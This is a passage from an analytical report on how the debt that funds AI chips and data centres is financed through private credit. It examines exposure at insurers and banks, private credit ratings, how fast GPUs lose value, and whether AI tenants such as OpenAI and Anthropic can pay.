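| Bank deposit | The bank lends to the SPV or to a private-credit fund | Owners of the SPV or fund, then the bank's shareholders |

An insurer's capital protects annuity holders, but workers with a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, have no comparable protection. Much of the public argument treats these two groups of savers alike.

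### Funds for individuals, and the 401(k) question

Wealthy individuals can already buy private credit through funds that allow limited withdrawals, and some funds accept ordinary investors. Individuals' share of US private-credit assets rose from almost nothing to about 13% in a decade, according to research by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the bank for central banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, cites that figure in its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026).

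401(k) plans are a much larger potential source of money, since Americans hold roughly $10 trillion in them. If employers moved 5% of that into private assets and a tenth of the amount moved went to compute, compute would receive $50 billion, a tenth of Nvidia's target.

Federal law does not prohibit private assets in a 401(k), but employers have mostly avoided them because workers can sue over high fees or poor results. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Labor Department to make such investments easier to offer, and in spring 2026 the department proposed a rule to protect employers who follow a set process when they choose investments. The rule was still only a proposal in April, and employers cannot rely on it until the department makes it final, so Foroohar (2026) overstated the change that month by writing in *Could US pensioners be swallowed by the next credit wave?* that the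 president had "cleared away legal barriers". Employers' legal risk also depends on the courts, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about hedge funds and private equity in Intel's retirement plans.

Foroohar mainly objects that Trump is inviting ordinary savers into private credit late in the cycle, when losses are more likely. That worry is reasonable for private credit generally, but it applies less clearly to Nvidia's platforms, since insurers and pension funds can supply most of the money with no change to 401(k) rules.

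### How much insurers, pension funds and banks hold

Published figures for the share of US life insurers' assets held in private credit range from 6% to more than a third, mostly because people define private credit differently.

The lowest figure comes from *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency* (Powell and Morris, 2026), a paper for the International Center for Law & Economics that counts only direct loans and privately rated structured debt, leaving out mortgages. Moody's used a broader measure that included every bond with a private rating, along with bonds whose value rests largely on the holder's own assumptions. By that measure, life insurers held $807 billion at the end of 2025, up from $685 billion a year earlier, according to *Growing private credit exposure raises liquidity and concentration risks* (Mixides, 2026).

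That was 20% of their bonds but only 13% of their total investments, which came to $6.1 trillion according to Wong and Vento (2026), in *U.S. Insurance Industry’s Cash and Invested Assets Grow to $9.6 Trillion*. Adding the $833 billion of mortgage loans that life insurers also hold raises the share to 27%. The research firm CreditSights estimates nearly a third, according to Berry (2026), in *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?*. All of these figures could be accurate, though critics usually quote the high ones and the industry the low ones.

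| What the figure covers | Size | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life insurers: direct loans and privately rated structured debt | About 6% of general-account assets | Measured from filings | Powell and Morris |
| North American life insurers: private placements and privately rated debt | About 10% of portfolios | Proxy from filings | Financial Stability Board |
| US life insurers: private and illiquid bonds | $807bn, or 13% of investments | Measured from filings | Mixides |
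| US life insurers: broad private credit | Nearly a third of assets | Estimate | Berry |
| North American life insurers: as above, with commercial mortgages and all private placements | 36.8% of investments | Moody's broad definition | Mixides |
| Banks: credit lines to private-credit funds | $220bn | Reported by national authorities | Financial Stability Board |
| Banks: the same | $270–500bn | Estimate from commercial data | Financial Stability Board |

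No comparable total exists for pension funds. The Financial Stability Board lists them among the main investors but gives a figure only for the euro area, where pension funds and insurers together make up 43% of the investors in private debt funds.

None of these figures shows AI debt separately, and for insurers the AI share is still unknown. The FSB's bank figures are a particularly poor guide because the FSB defines private credit as lending to medium-sized companies, which leaves out most loans secured by GPUs. Banks also lend to data centres directly. Barclays alone wanted default protection on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt, according to *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (Duarte and Shaw, 2026).

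Apollo put about $38 billion into infrastructure, digital platforms and compute between 2022 and 2025, according to the actuarial firm Milliman. That total includes far more than loans against chips, and Athene may not hold all of it. November's SpaceX notes alone came to $44 billion, so figures for the end of 2025 are a poor guide to current exposure.

If US life insurers bought half of the $500 billion, they would own $250 billion of compute debt, or about 4% of their investments. That would equal 46% of their capital and surplus, the money that protects policyholders, which totaled $538.8 billion in September 2025. A 20% loss on the debt would cost them $50 billion, or 9% of that capital, which would be serious but which the industry could absorb.

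Some insurers are much more exposed than the industry average. The ten largest holders own 44% of the $807 billion in private and illiquid debt but only 24% of the industry's bonds. By my arithmetic from Moody's figures, such debt makes up about 37% of those ten insurers' bonds and 15% of everyone else's. Barclays found that private credit exceeded 15% at some insurers with ties to private equity, including Athene and KKR's Global Atlantic, according to Insurance Business' *US life insurers' private credit push is creating liquidity and concentration risks*.

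### Private ratings

The xAI vehicle's debt has a private rating, which the agency shares with the borrower and the lenders but does not publish. At the end of 2025, life insurers held $483 billion of privately rated bonds, 12% of all their bonds. Such bonds made up 9.7% of their purchases in the third quarter of that year, and 94.7% of those purchases were investment grade, according to S&P Global (2026).

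A loan's rating determines how much capital an insurer must hold against it. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate, sets the standards. CoreWeave's investment-grade loan from March 2026 would carry a basic capital charge of about $1 million per $100 million of debt, while its lower-rated loans from May and August would carry about $4.5 million. The insurer, its manager and the borrower therefore all gain from a higher rating, and outsiders cannot check ratings that are kept private.

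The Financial Stability Board notes that small, lesser-known agencies supply many of these ratings, and cites reports that some are inflated. *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a Columbia Business School working paper, also criticises them. KBRA, which sells private ratings and so has an interest in the outcome, replies in *Private Credit* that the paper's conclusion is "considerably narrower and economically more modest" than its title implies.

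According to Moody's, about 9% of life insurers' private and illiquid bonds are below investment grade, compared with 5% of all their bonds. This suggests a moderate difference in quality, but many of the grades are the disputed private ratings, so the comparison cannot show whether those ratings are too generous.

The NAIC can now challenge a rating that differs from its own analysis by three notches or more, according to its *State Regulatory Oversight of Private Credit and Complex Investments*. Cutting CoreWeave's March loan by three notches would leave it investment grade but roughly double its capital charge. Press reports said the power took effect on 1 January 2026, but KBRA wrote that the NAIC had delayed it. The NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026) record a report that the process was operational by that meeting. A broader plan to assess the rating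 agencies themselves was still in draft.

Some insurers also use ratings to reduce the capital they must hold against investments in private-credit funds. An insurer that buys a stake in such a fund normally faces a high capital charge, as it would for shares. With a rated note feeder, a second vehicle invests in the fund and issues rated notes, and the insurer buys mostly notes. Much the same loans back its investment, but the capital charge is lower. Moody's has warned that the credit risk in these structures is untested (Rosanes, 2026, *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny*).

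### Loans from the owner, and reinsurance offshore

Privately owned insurers' share of US life insurance assets rose from 2.5% to nearly 20% in 14 years (Recamara, 2026, *Privately-owned insurers now hold nearly 20% of US life industry assets*). Many of these insurers belong to firms that also arrange loans. Such a firm can earn a fee for making a loan and then sell the loan to its own insurer, which may not bargain as hard as an unrelated buyer would.

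*The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) calls insurers linked to private equity "dumping grounds for bad loans". According to BIS research, structured securities made up about 27% of these insurers' portfolios at the end of 2024, against 12% for other large insurers. In September 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the NAIC whether state regulators could keep up, pointing to an insurer whose reported related-party holdings had grown more than tenfold (Sellers, 2026, *Warren presses insurance regulators for answers on private credit ties*).

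Complex holdings are not necessarily bad, though, and Dayen's charge requires owners to harm companies they profit from. Apollo made more from Athene's spread in the second quarter of 2026 than from fees, so it would lose money itself if the loans went bad. KBRA's *Private Credit and Life Insurer Solvency* says critics rely on assumptions that go well beyond their evidence. Owners still have a conflict of interest, particularly those that take large fees and have little of their own capital in the insurer.

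Offshore reinsurance makes this risk harder to see. A US insurer can pay a reinsurer, often in Bermuda, to take over part of what it owes policyholders, along with matching assets. Local rules may require the reinsurer to hold less capital than US rules would. If the reinsurer fails, the US insurer generally still owes policyholders the money.

A growing share of this business goes to sidecars, reinsurers that outside investors help to fund. According to *Private credit backs your clients' annuities, but disclosure is thin* (Rosanes, 2026), Bermuda's sidecar market for life insurance and annuities has quadrupled since 2021, and most of these vehicles do not disclose their assets. Some of the assets may be missing from US filings, which would make the exposures measured above too low.

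The trend may be slowing. The reserves life insurers passed to reinsurers grew by about 7% in 2025, after more than 10% in each of the previous four years, according to AM Best (2026), an insurance rating agency. Bermuda has introduced new disclosure rules, and the NAIC now requires US insurers to test whether the assets behind these deals would cover claims in moderately bad conditions.

### Withdrawal limits and bank credit

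A fund that holds five-year loans cannot repay all its investors at once. Many funds sold to individuals therefore limit withdrawals, often to 5% of the fund's value each quarter. If investors holding 20% of the fund want to leave, withdrawing all their money takes more than a year. The Financial Stability Board reports that several funds received withdrawal requests above their limits in early 2026. Enforcing the limits saved the funds from selling loans at low prices, but may have prompted more investors to request withdrawals.

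The limit also gives investors a reason to leave early if they think the fund values its loans too highly, because those who redeem before the fund marks them down pass the loss to those who stay. The FSB found that many funds update their valuations only quarterly and have considerable discretion over them.

Annuity holders are less likely to rush to withdraw their money, because most pay a penalty for doing so early. Insurers can also raise cash by borrowing from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders. This borrowing has already reached a record, according to *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators* (Rosanes, 2026), so some insurers may have less room to borrow in a crisis.

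Banks add to the risk by lending to the funds. If investors put $1 billion into a fund and it borrows another $1 billion, a 10% loss on its loans costs the investors 20% of their money. Banks are better protected because the investors lose first. Banks' reported loans to private-credit funds are also less than 0.5% of their total assets. But many banks also provide credit lines to the companies that borrow from these funds, and the funds and companies could draw on their lines at the same time.

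Banks can also pass on the risk. Barclays approached insurers for protection on its AI debt. If other banks do the same, insurers could be exposed to data centres through the policies they sell as well as through their investments, though different insurers may hold each exposure.

### What regulators have found about AI lending

The NAIC's review of insurers' data centre holdings is the closest official look at the AI debt in their portfolios. Insurers have bought investment-grade debt from projects still under construction. According to *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026), the NAIC is examining the tenants' credit, the clauses that let tenants leave, and the builders' record of delays and cost overruns. The exit clauses matter in deals like Hyperion, where Meta can leave after four years but the debt runs until 2049.

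International bodies have mostly studied the wider market. BIS researchers found that private lending to AI companies has grown quickly but is still a small part of the average private-credit fund. They also found that AI loans are larger than other loans but have similar maturities and interest spreads, so lenders did not seem to be charging much extra for the risk that AI falls short of expectations.

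The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that risks to financial stability would probably grow if AI companies borrowed as much as forecasters expected. It used a Morgan Stanley projection that private credit would supply $800 billion between 2025 and 2028, which Morgan Stanley has since cut to about $700 billion. The International Monetary Fund has focused on funds sold to individuals, which allow easier withdrawals and are therefore more likely to face requests for cash they don't have.

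The FSB concluded that private credit is "untested" at its present size and that a severe downturn could expose several weaknesses together, though it did not predict a crisis. Its most consistent complaint was about data, a problem the NAIC shares. In June, NAIC staff told a group of state regulators that insurers describe their hardest-to-value assets so differently that the reports are difficult to compare. Auditors told an NAIC meeting in August that a clean audit opinion does not mean every investment is valued correctly. Insurers will have to give more detail on private placements in their reports for the end of 2026, which should allow a better estimate of their AI debt.

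### The managers' reply

In NVIDIA's press release, Jim Zelter cited Apollo's "flexible, long-term capital base" as a foundation for the AI buildout. Managers argue that an insurer whose payments aren't due for years can hold a loan through a slump, while a bank or a fund facing withdrawals might have to sell. If the loan is repaid, a temporary fall in its price costs the insurer little.

Loans against GPUs are too short for a pension that pays out over 30 years, but a five-year loan that repays principal steadily is a good match for the many popular annuities that guarantee a return for only three to ten years. Waiting out a slump helps lenders less with GPUs than with most collateral. An office building or a power station may recover its value afterward, but GPUs keep aging during the slump and may be worth less at the end of it than at the start.

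Managers also point out that insurers mostly buy senior debt, and Moody's found that insurers' asset-backed holdings are generally senior and secured. In the xAI vehicle, for example, the owners' 35% stake would absorb losses first. But the protection varies widely between deals, and equity made up only about 8% of the Hyperion financing.

Powell and Morris offer the best statistical support for the managers. They examined insurers' filings and found no link between private-credit holdings and a higher risk of insolvency. This counts against the claim that private credit has already weakened insurers. But it is weaker evidence of how insurers would fare in a severe credit slump, because much of the growth in these holdings has come since the last one.

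The managers' last argument is that insurers are diversified. An insurer with 1% of its assets in one SPV's notes can survive losing all of them. But the same insurer may also own bonds from Meta and Oracle, notes that depend on SpaceX, and mortgages on data centres. Although these appear as separate investments in its accounts, they could all lose value together if AI earns less than expected. An insurer has to add up every investment that depends on AI to judge its exposure, and public filings do not yet give outsiders enough information to do the same.

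## How long AI chips keep their value

An insurer that holds compute debt relies on the tenant's rent for repayment and on the chips as collateral if the rent falls short. The repayment schedule is fixed at the start, but nobody knows how fast the chips will lose value. If they lose value faster than the borrower repays, they can end up worth less than the remaining debt.

Nvidia and many lenders disagree about how long AI chips keep their value. Bankers and credit managers doubt that chips can serve as long-term collateral, according to *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), an October Reuters report in Gulf Times. Nvidia maintains that its chips can earn revenue for a decade, but Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management called Wall Street "much more conservative."

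### Physical, accounting and economic life

A chip's physical life is how long it works. GPUs in data centres fail at roughly 9% a year. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) gives this figure and traces it to Meta's report on training Llama 3. At that rate, 62% of a cluster's GPUs would still work after five years without repairs. Operators can replace failed units, so breakdowns are mostly a running cost.

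Accounting life is the period over which a company spreads the cost of a chip in its accounts. If a company buys $10 billion of chips, spreading the cost over six years reduces annual profit by $1.67 billion, compared with $3.33 billion over three years. The choice of period changes reported profit but not the cash that comes in.

Economic life, which matters most to lenders, is how long a chip earns more than it costs to run. A newer chip can end it while the old one still works perfectly. Suppose an old chip rents for $2.70 an hour and produces 10 million tokens in that time, so the customer pays 27 cents per million. A newer chip rents for $5.40 an hour and produces 36 million, or 15 cents per million. A customer who can rent either chip and cares only about cost per token will pay at most $1.50 an hour for the old one. If power, space and staff cost $0.70 an hour, that 44% fall in rent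 cuts the income available to lenders and owners by 60%, from $2.00 an hour to $0.80.

How long the old chip is worth running depends heavily on how fast its rent falls. If the rent falls by 10% a year from $2.70, it will cover the $0.70 running cost for almost 13 years. If it falls by 30% a year, it will cover that cost for less than four.

### H100 rents since 2023

NVIDIA cites the continued use of the A100 and rising rents for the H100, which it announced in 2022. The rent on a one-year H100 contract rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The median on-demand price, for customers who rent without a long commitment, rose from about $2.00 to $2.70 between October and June.

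The one-year figures match those in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, so the two should probably be counted as one piece of evidence. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. It covers negotiated contracts, which make up most of the business, while many other indices rely on advertised prices. But it also arranges some rentals itself. It describes the October price, where Nvidia's comparison starts, as a low.

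Rents had fallen a long way before then. In mid-2023 Amazon's cloud business often listed a machine with eight H100s at more than $60 an hour, or over $7.50 per chip, according to IntuitionLabs. Amazon cut its H100 prices by about 44% in June 2025. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that an index from the data firm Silicon Data fell 23% in the nine months to that June. Its headline figure, a 64% drop from a peak of $8 in late 2024, is less reliable, because Silicon Data's index was already near $3 in September 2024. The $8 was probably a list price that few customers were paying by then.

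An earlier SemiAnalysis analysis reported that on-demand H100 prices fell significantly within a single month, before Blackwell, the next generation, was deployed. The growing supply of H100s was apparently enough to lower prices.

The reference guide *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* compares Silicon Data's index for 2026 with one from Ornn, which also publishes compute prices. Silicon Data's index rose gently in the spring, while Ornn's jumped and then dropped, but they ended May within a cent of each other. The height of Ornn's jump is uncertain because the guide puts it at about $3.20, while LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* gives a record of $2.94. The latest readings are in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

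| Measure of H100 rent | Price per chip per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon list price | Above $7.50 (mid-2023) | IntuitionLabs |
| Silicon Data index | $3.06 (September 2024), $2.36 (June 2025) | Crosley |
| Silicon Data index | $2.64 (late May 2026) | *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* |
| One-year contracts | $1.70 (October 2025), $2.35 (March 2026) | SemiAnalysis |
| On-demand median | $2.00 (October 2025), $2.70 (June 2026) | NVIDIA |
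| Completed rentals from AI clouds | $2.74 (16 October 2026) | EconoTimes |
| Advertised on-demand median | $3.53 (mid-October 2026) | EconoTimes |

Only readings from the same series are comparable. Silicon Data's index rose 12% between June 2025 and late May 2026, which supports Nvidia's claim that rents recovered, but it was still 14% below its September 2024 level. Rents then held up into the autumn, with the measure of completed rentals rising 4.6% in the month to 16 October despite a small fall in the final week. Advertised prices were in a similar range in November, when *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) cited a median of about $3.39.

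Lenders cannot tell from rents what the hardware would sell for. A market for used A100s and H100s opened in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), but prices for loose chips are a poor guide to the value of a large installed cluster. Owners may soon be able to protect themselves against falling rents by selling futures, which would earn them money if rents fell. In August, Dina's *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (2026) reported that the derivatives exchange CME would list futures on H100 and B200 rents. Most new futures trade mainly in contracts that expire within a few months, though, so they would not help much with a five-year loan.

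### The case for a short life

Nvidia now releases new AI chips about once a year. Over the life of a five-year loan made in 2026, it will probably release four or five newer generations, each with cheaper output than the last. In March 2025 Jensen Huang joked that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100.

How long AI chips keep their value is unsettled, even among companies that know their own equipment far better than outsiders do. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. It had lengthened the period from five years to six only a year earlier. In the same month that Amazon shortened it, Meta lengthened the accounting life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

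Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that AI equipment lasts only two to three years. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to SemiAnalysis, many financial analysts at the time criticised any cloud company that depreciated such equipment over six years.

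Rental prices in 2026 are strong evidence against a useful life of only two or three years. The H100 has been widely available since 2023, and customers still pay $2.74 an hour to rent one. Some have renewed contracts at the rate they agreed two or three years ago. Huang's joke has also been wrong so far. But the sceptics' broader argument, that newer chips push down the price of older ones, could still be correct if a shortage has only delayed the decline.

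### Durable value or a shortage

The A100 is the best evidence that AI chips can keep their value. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that customers were renting 74% of on-demand A100 capacity in March 2026 and 90% in September. Over the same period, the capacity on offer grew by 13% and the price rose by 20%. Customers were therefore renting about 37% more capacity at a higher price, so demand for the six-year-old chip grew.

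Ornn suggests that open-weight models help explain the rise in A100 rents. Developers publish these trained models, so anyone can run them on whatever hardware is cheapest. Ornn put the cost of a million output tokens from one such model, gpt-oss-120b, at 12 cents on rented A100s running at full capacity, 15 cents on B200s (a Blackwell chip) and 27 cents on H100s. The A100 and H100 tests used different software setups, so the ranking is rough, and Ornn doesn't claim to have shown that open-weight models caused the increase in rents. Still, plenty of AI work isn't urgent and can run on old chips if they are cheap enough.

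There was also a severe shortage of GPUs. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some tenants were subletting parts of their clusters. A sharp rise in memory prices had made new servers much more expensive, and some operators delayed or cancelled orders. This kept new chips off the market and raised the value of old ones, but the effect would end if memory became cheaper.

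Ornn's token costs give a rough estimate of how much the shortage adds to H100 rents. A B200 produced tokens for 27–44% less than an H100 across the two models Ornn tested, under both its full-use and more realistic assumptions. If customers could rent as many B200s as they wanted at September's prices, H100 rents would have to fall by about that much, from $2.74 to between $1.50 and $2.00, to compete on the same work. This overstates the shortage's effect if some customers prefer H100s for other reasons (SemiAnalysis says they can be the best value for training), and understates it if B200 rents would fall too.

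Prices for long contracts also imply that rents will fall. Ornn publishes estimated rents by contract length, and the five-year rent is well below the one-month rent for every chip. Comparing the three-year and five-year rents gives an implied rent for the fourth and fifth years.

| Chip | Five-year rent as a share of one-month rent | Implied rent in years four and five | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
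| A100 | 80% | 74% | 7% |
| H100 | 60% | 47% | 17% |
| H200 | 44% | 33% | 24% |
| B200 | 54% | 31% | 25% |
| B300 | 54% | 43% | 19% |

The last column assumes a steady fall over about four years. The figures are analysts' estimates, not offers to trade, and owners normally accept a lower rent in return for a long commitment, so the true expected fall is probably smaller. The pattern still matters to lenders because new loans mostly finance new chips. The A100 has already lost most of the advantage it had when it was new, so its steadiness now is a poor guide to a B200's first five years.

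Lenders need an older chip's rent to cover the debt, and that rent can rise even as the gap between it and a newer chip's rent widens. B200s cost only $0.28 an hour more to rent than H200s in November 2025, when supply was plentiful, but the gap later widened to $1.80. Tunguz, a venture investor, reads this gap as another sign of depreciation, though H100 rents rose during the same months.

Old chips will probably stay useful for longer than sceptics expected in 2025, but part of their current rent is probably due to the shortage. A chip can work for ten years and still earn very little in the last five. Nvidia has not said how much rent those long-lived A100s bring in.

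### What a five-year loan can withstand

The earlier example, in which an SPV borrows $8 billion at 6% to buy $10 billion of systems, can show how much depreciation lenders could tolerate. One version of the loan repays everything in five equal annual payments, and the other leaves $2.5 billion due at the end.

A chip's value usually falls faster than its rent, because running costs stay the same and fewer earning years remain. The old chip rents for $2.70 and costs $0.70 to run, and its value here is everything it will earn after running costs. If its rent falls by 25% a year, as Ornn's estimates imply for the B200, its value falls by 42% in the first year. Silicon Data's index fell by an average of close to 8% a year between September 2024 and May 2026. If the chip's rent falls at that rate and it works for ten years, about a third of its value remains after five. The table therefore uses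 a fast decline in value of 40% a year and a slow one of 20%.

| After year | Debt, fully amortising | Debt, with $2.5bn left to the end | Chips, losing 20% a year | Chips, losing 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8.00bn | $8.00bn | $10.00bn | $10.00bn |
| 1 | $6.58bn | $7.02bn | $8.00bn | $6.00bn |
| 2 | $5.08bn | $5.99bn | $6.40bn | $3.60bn |
| 3 | $3.48bn | $4.89bn | $5.12bn | $2.16bn |
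| 4 | $1.79bn | $3.73bn | $4.10bn | $1.30bn |
| 5 | None | $2.50bn | $3.28bn | $0.78bn |

In the slow case, the chips' value always covers both loans, though by the third year the margin on the loan with the lump sum is only $0.23 billion. In the fast case, the chips' value falls $1.48 billion short of the fully amortising loan after two years. After three years, it falls $2.73 billion short of the loan with the lump sum, and that shortfall is more than half of what the SPV still owes.

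Lenders on the fully amortising loan are covered throughout if the chips lose less than about 29% of their value each year. For the loan with the lump sum, the limit is about 21%. Both limits lie between the slow and fast cases, and too little is known about the true rate to be confident that it is below either.

The gap between the debt and the chips' value is largest in the middle of the loan. In the fast case, the lump sum exceeds the chips' value by $1.72 billion at the end of year five. Nvidia's residual-value support could cover that shortfall, but a tenant that defaulted after three years would leave a larger one.

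Lending less at the start reduces the lender's shortfall if the chips lose value quickly. CoreWeave borrowed a reported 70 cents for each dollar of hardware in its first large GPU-backed loan, in August 2023, according to Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral*. At 70% instead of 80%, the fully amortising loan's shortfall after three years of fast decline would drop from $1.32 billion to $0.89 billion.

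### How lenders and rating agencies treat old chips

CoreWeave's lenders have chosen an assumption between Nvidia's and Burry's. According to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the lenders negotiated a formula that writes the chips down evenly to zero over six years. That is much stricter than Nvidia's ten years, but in the early years it is more generous than the fast case, because it values three-year-old chips at half their cost instead of 22%.

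The same lenders base the amount they will lend on contracted revenue and debt-service cover. Their agreements also bar CoreWeave from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, and the AI cloud companies IREN and Nscale have agreements with the same restriction. The lenders are evidently lending mainly against the income, and want to keep the servers where they can generate it.

The rating agency KBRA also focuses on whether customers will keep paying. In its research on re-leasing, it considers four situations: the contract expires, the same customer extends it, a new customer takes over, or the owner installs newer chips. It also looks at what kinds of work the chips suit, how hard it would be for a customer to leave, and how much power each unit of computing needs.

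A customer with a lot of data and software on a cluster may renew even if newer chips are somewhat cheaper. However, passing electricity costs on to customers, which protects the SPV's income during the contract, gives them another reason to leave when the contract ends, warns the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. If the plan is to install newer chips, lenders may have to choose between letting the SPV save cash for the chips and taking that cash as repayment.

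KBRA's *AI Compute Infrastructure* counts against Nvidia's claim that compute is becoming an asset class. It states that the field "is not a single credit category", and that the hardware alone matters less than how durable the income is. Two SPVs with identical chips could deserve very different ratings, depending on whether repayment comes from a project's cash flow, from leases and resale, or from a company's own credit.

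The bankers who spoke to Reuters took a similar view. Three said Nvidia might have to guarantee every deal or find customers with investment-grade credit to pay the rent, according to Gulf Times. One source said that tens of billions of dollars of loans in preparation would probably have strong guarantees and contracts. These bankers were outside the original group of six firms, and some might want a rival's plan to struggle, but the deals they described would rely less on chip values than Nvidia first proposed.

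### Buildings, land and power

The site usually outlasts the chips, and Cape Fear Advisors argues that the powered and cooled data hall is the scarce asset, whatever equipment it holds. Operators therefore rarely dismantle a cluster when its contract ends, and instead offer the machines to another customer or to the same one at a new price.

If the alternative is leaving the machines idle, an owner will accept any price above the cost of running them. A customer will pay at most what it would cost to provide its own computing. That upper limit may be fairly low for a customer such as Microsoft, which supplied about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and spent $115.9 billion on its own capital projects in its 2026 financial year.

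Owners often have a third option, which is to replace the old chips with new ones. A power shortage can then hurt the lender. If chips are scarce but power is available, an old cluster keeps running because it takes up little space that its owner could use more profitably. If new chips are plentiful but power is scarce, a more efficient chip could earn more from each megawatt that an H100 uses. The owner of the hall would then want the old chips out while they still worked, and they would have to be moved to another powered site. Chips and power were both scarce in 2026, which is about the best combination for owners of old chips.

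A lender's position therefore depends on whether the SPV owns the building and power connection, which outlast the chips. If it does, as some infrastructure funds intend, lenders could use the building to attract a new tenant with newer equipment. If it owns only chips in someone else's building, lenders would have to keep paying the landlord for space and power while they looked for a new tenant.

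Lenders who take over a cluster would also need people who know how to run it. McNulty points out that the lenders behind a $5 billion debt facility for xAI in 2025 have the right to take over its Colossus cluster near Memphis and rent it to other AI companies. The cluster's value to them would depend on how well xAI had maintained it and whether the engineers stayed, and lenders can't judge either from the price of an H100.

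## Whether the companies renting the chips can pay

If lenders can't be sure what used chips will sell for, they have to rely on the tenant's rent. But Nvidia acknowledged in its filing for the quarter to July 2026 that the tenants it most wants to help, AI clouds and AI labs, lack investment-grade financing capacity. A lender who makes a five-year loan in late 2026 needs such a company to keep paying until late 2031.

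### Hyperscalers

Hyperscalers are the safest tenants because most of their income comes from businesses, such as advertising and online retail, that would survive a fall in demand for AI. If demand fell, a hyperscaler could stop building data centres and pay its existing rent from its other profits. S&P rates Meta AA-, the fourth-highest of the ten investment-grade ratings.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, according to 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), a Chinese account of a Goldman Sachs credit report. Microsoft sold more than $25 billion of dollar bonds, its first since 2017. By early November, the five had borrowed $296 billion in the bond market that year, more than the $250 billion Goldman had expected for the full year. Goldman now expects them to borrow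 another $440 billion in 2027.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) reports that the company expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. Together, these figures suggest that it will spend about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027.

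Much of that will go to compute. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion through 2030, or $150 billion a year if spread evenly over five years.

The plan requires OpenAI to triple its revenue in a year, and its recent growth has been uneven. Revenue rose by around 50% between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). But annualised revenue, the current pace of sales projected over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) adds that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections.

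If revenue in 2027 also fell 20% short and spending didn't change, OpenAI would use up $61 billion that year instead of $40 billion. The extra $21 billion is about what it is trying to raise in its current funding round, and it has already had to give investors more time to decide. OpenAI could instead buy less compute, but that would hurt lenders to the data centres it had planned to fill.

OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies and doesn't publish its cash balance, so outsiders can't tell how long it could pay its rent without new funding. Lenders to its projects have looked for others to back its payments, as Nvidia did by guaranteeing part of the rent in Ohio.

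### Anthropic

Anthropic's finances are much stronger than OpenAI's. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and that it had about $3.45 billion left after operating costs and capital spending. In the third quarter alone, its revenue was $16.8 billion and its operating loss was $567 million, compared with an operating loss of about $13.5 billion at OpenAI.

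It also has $900.9 billion in commitments, mostly for compute, according to the final prospectus for its November share sale, cited in Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). The payments run until 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Craig Manchuck, a bond fund manager at Osterweis Capital Management, wrongly described the commitments as falling over the next two years.

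The first year's payments slightly exceed Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67 billion. But Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit in September, and it raised another $119.5 billion in November. If its revenue covered only its other costs, and the payments after the first year were spread evenly through the end of 2030, that money would cover its commitments until about the middle of 2029. A five-year loan made in late 2026 would still have more than two years to run at that point.

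That may be why lenders don't expect Anthropic to get an investment-grade rating soon, despite its cash. KBRA rated it BB+ in June, one step below investment grade. KBRA had too little information for a full financial model, so it used a risk score instead, according to *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026). In November, managers of large bond funds expected the major agencies to rate Anthropic in the BB range. Blackstone, one of Nvidia's six partners, had earlier expected an investment-grade rating but told investors in the autumn that the rating might be lower, according to *FT* (EconoTimes, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times report.

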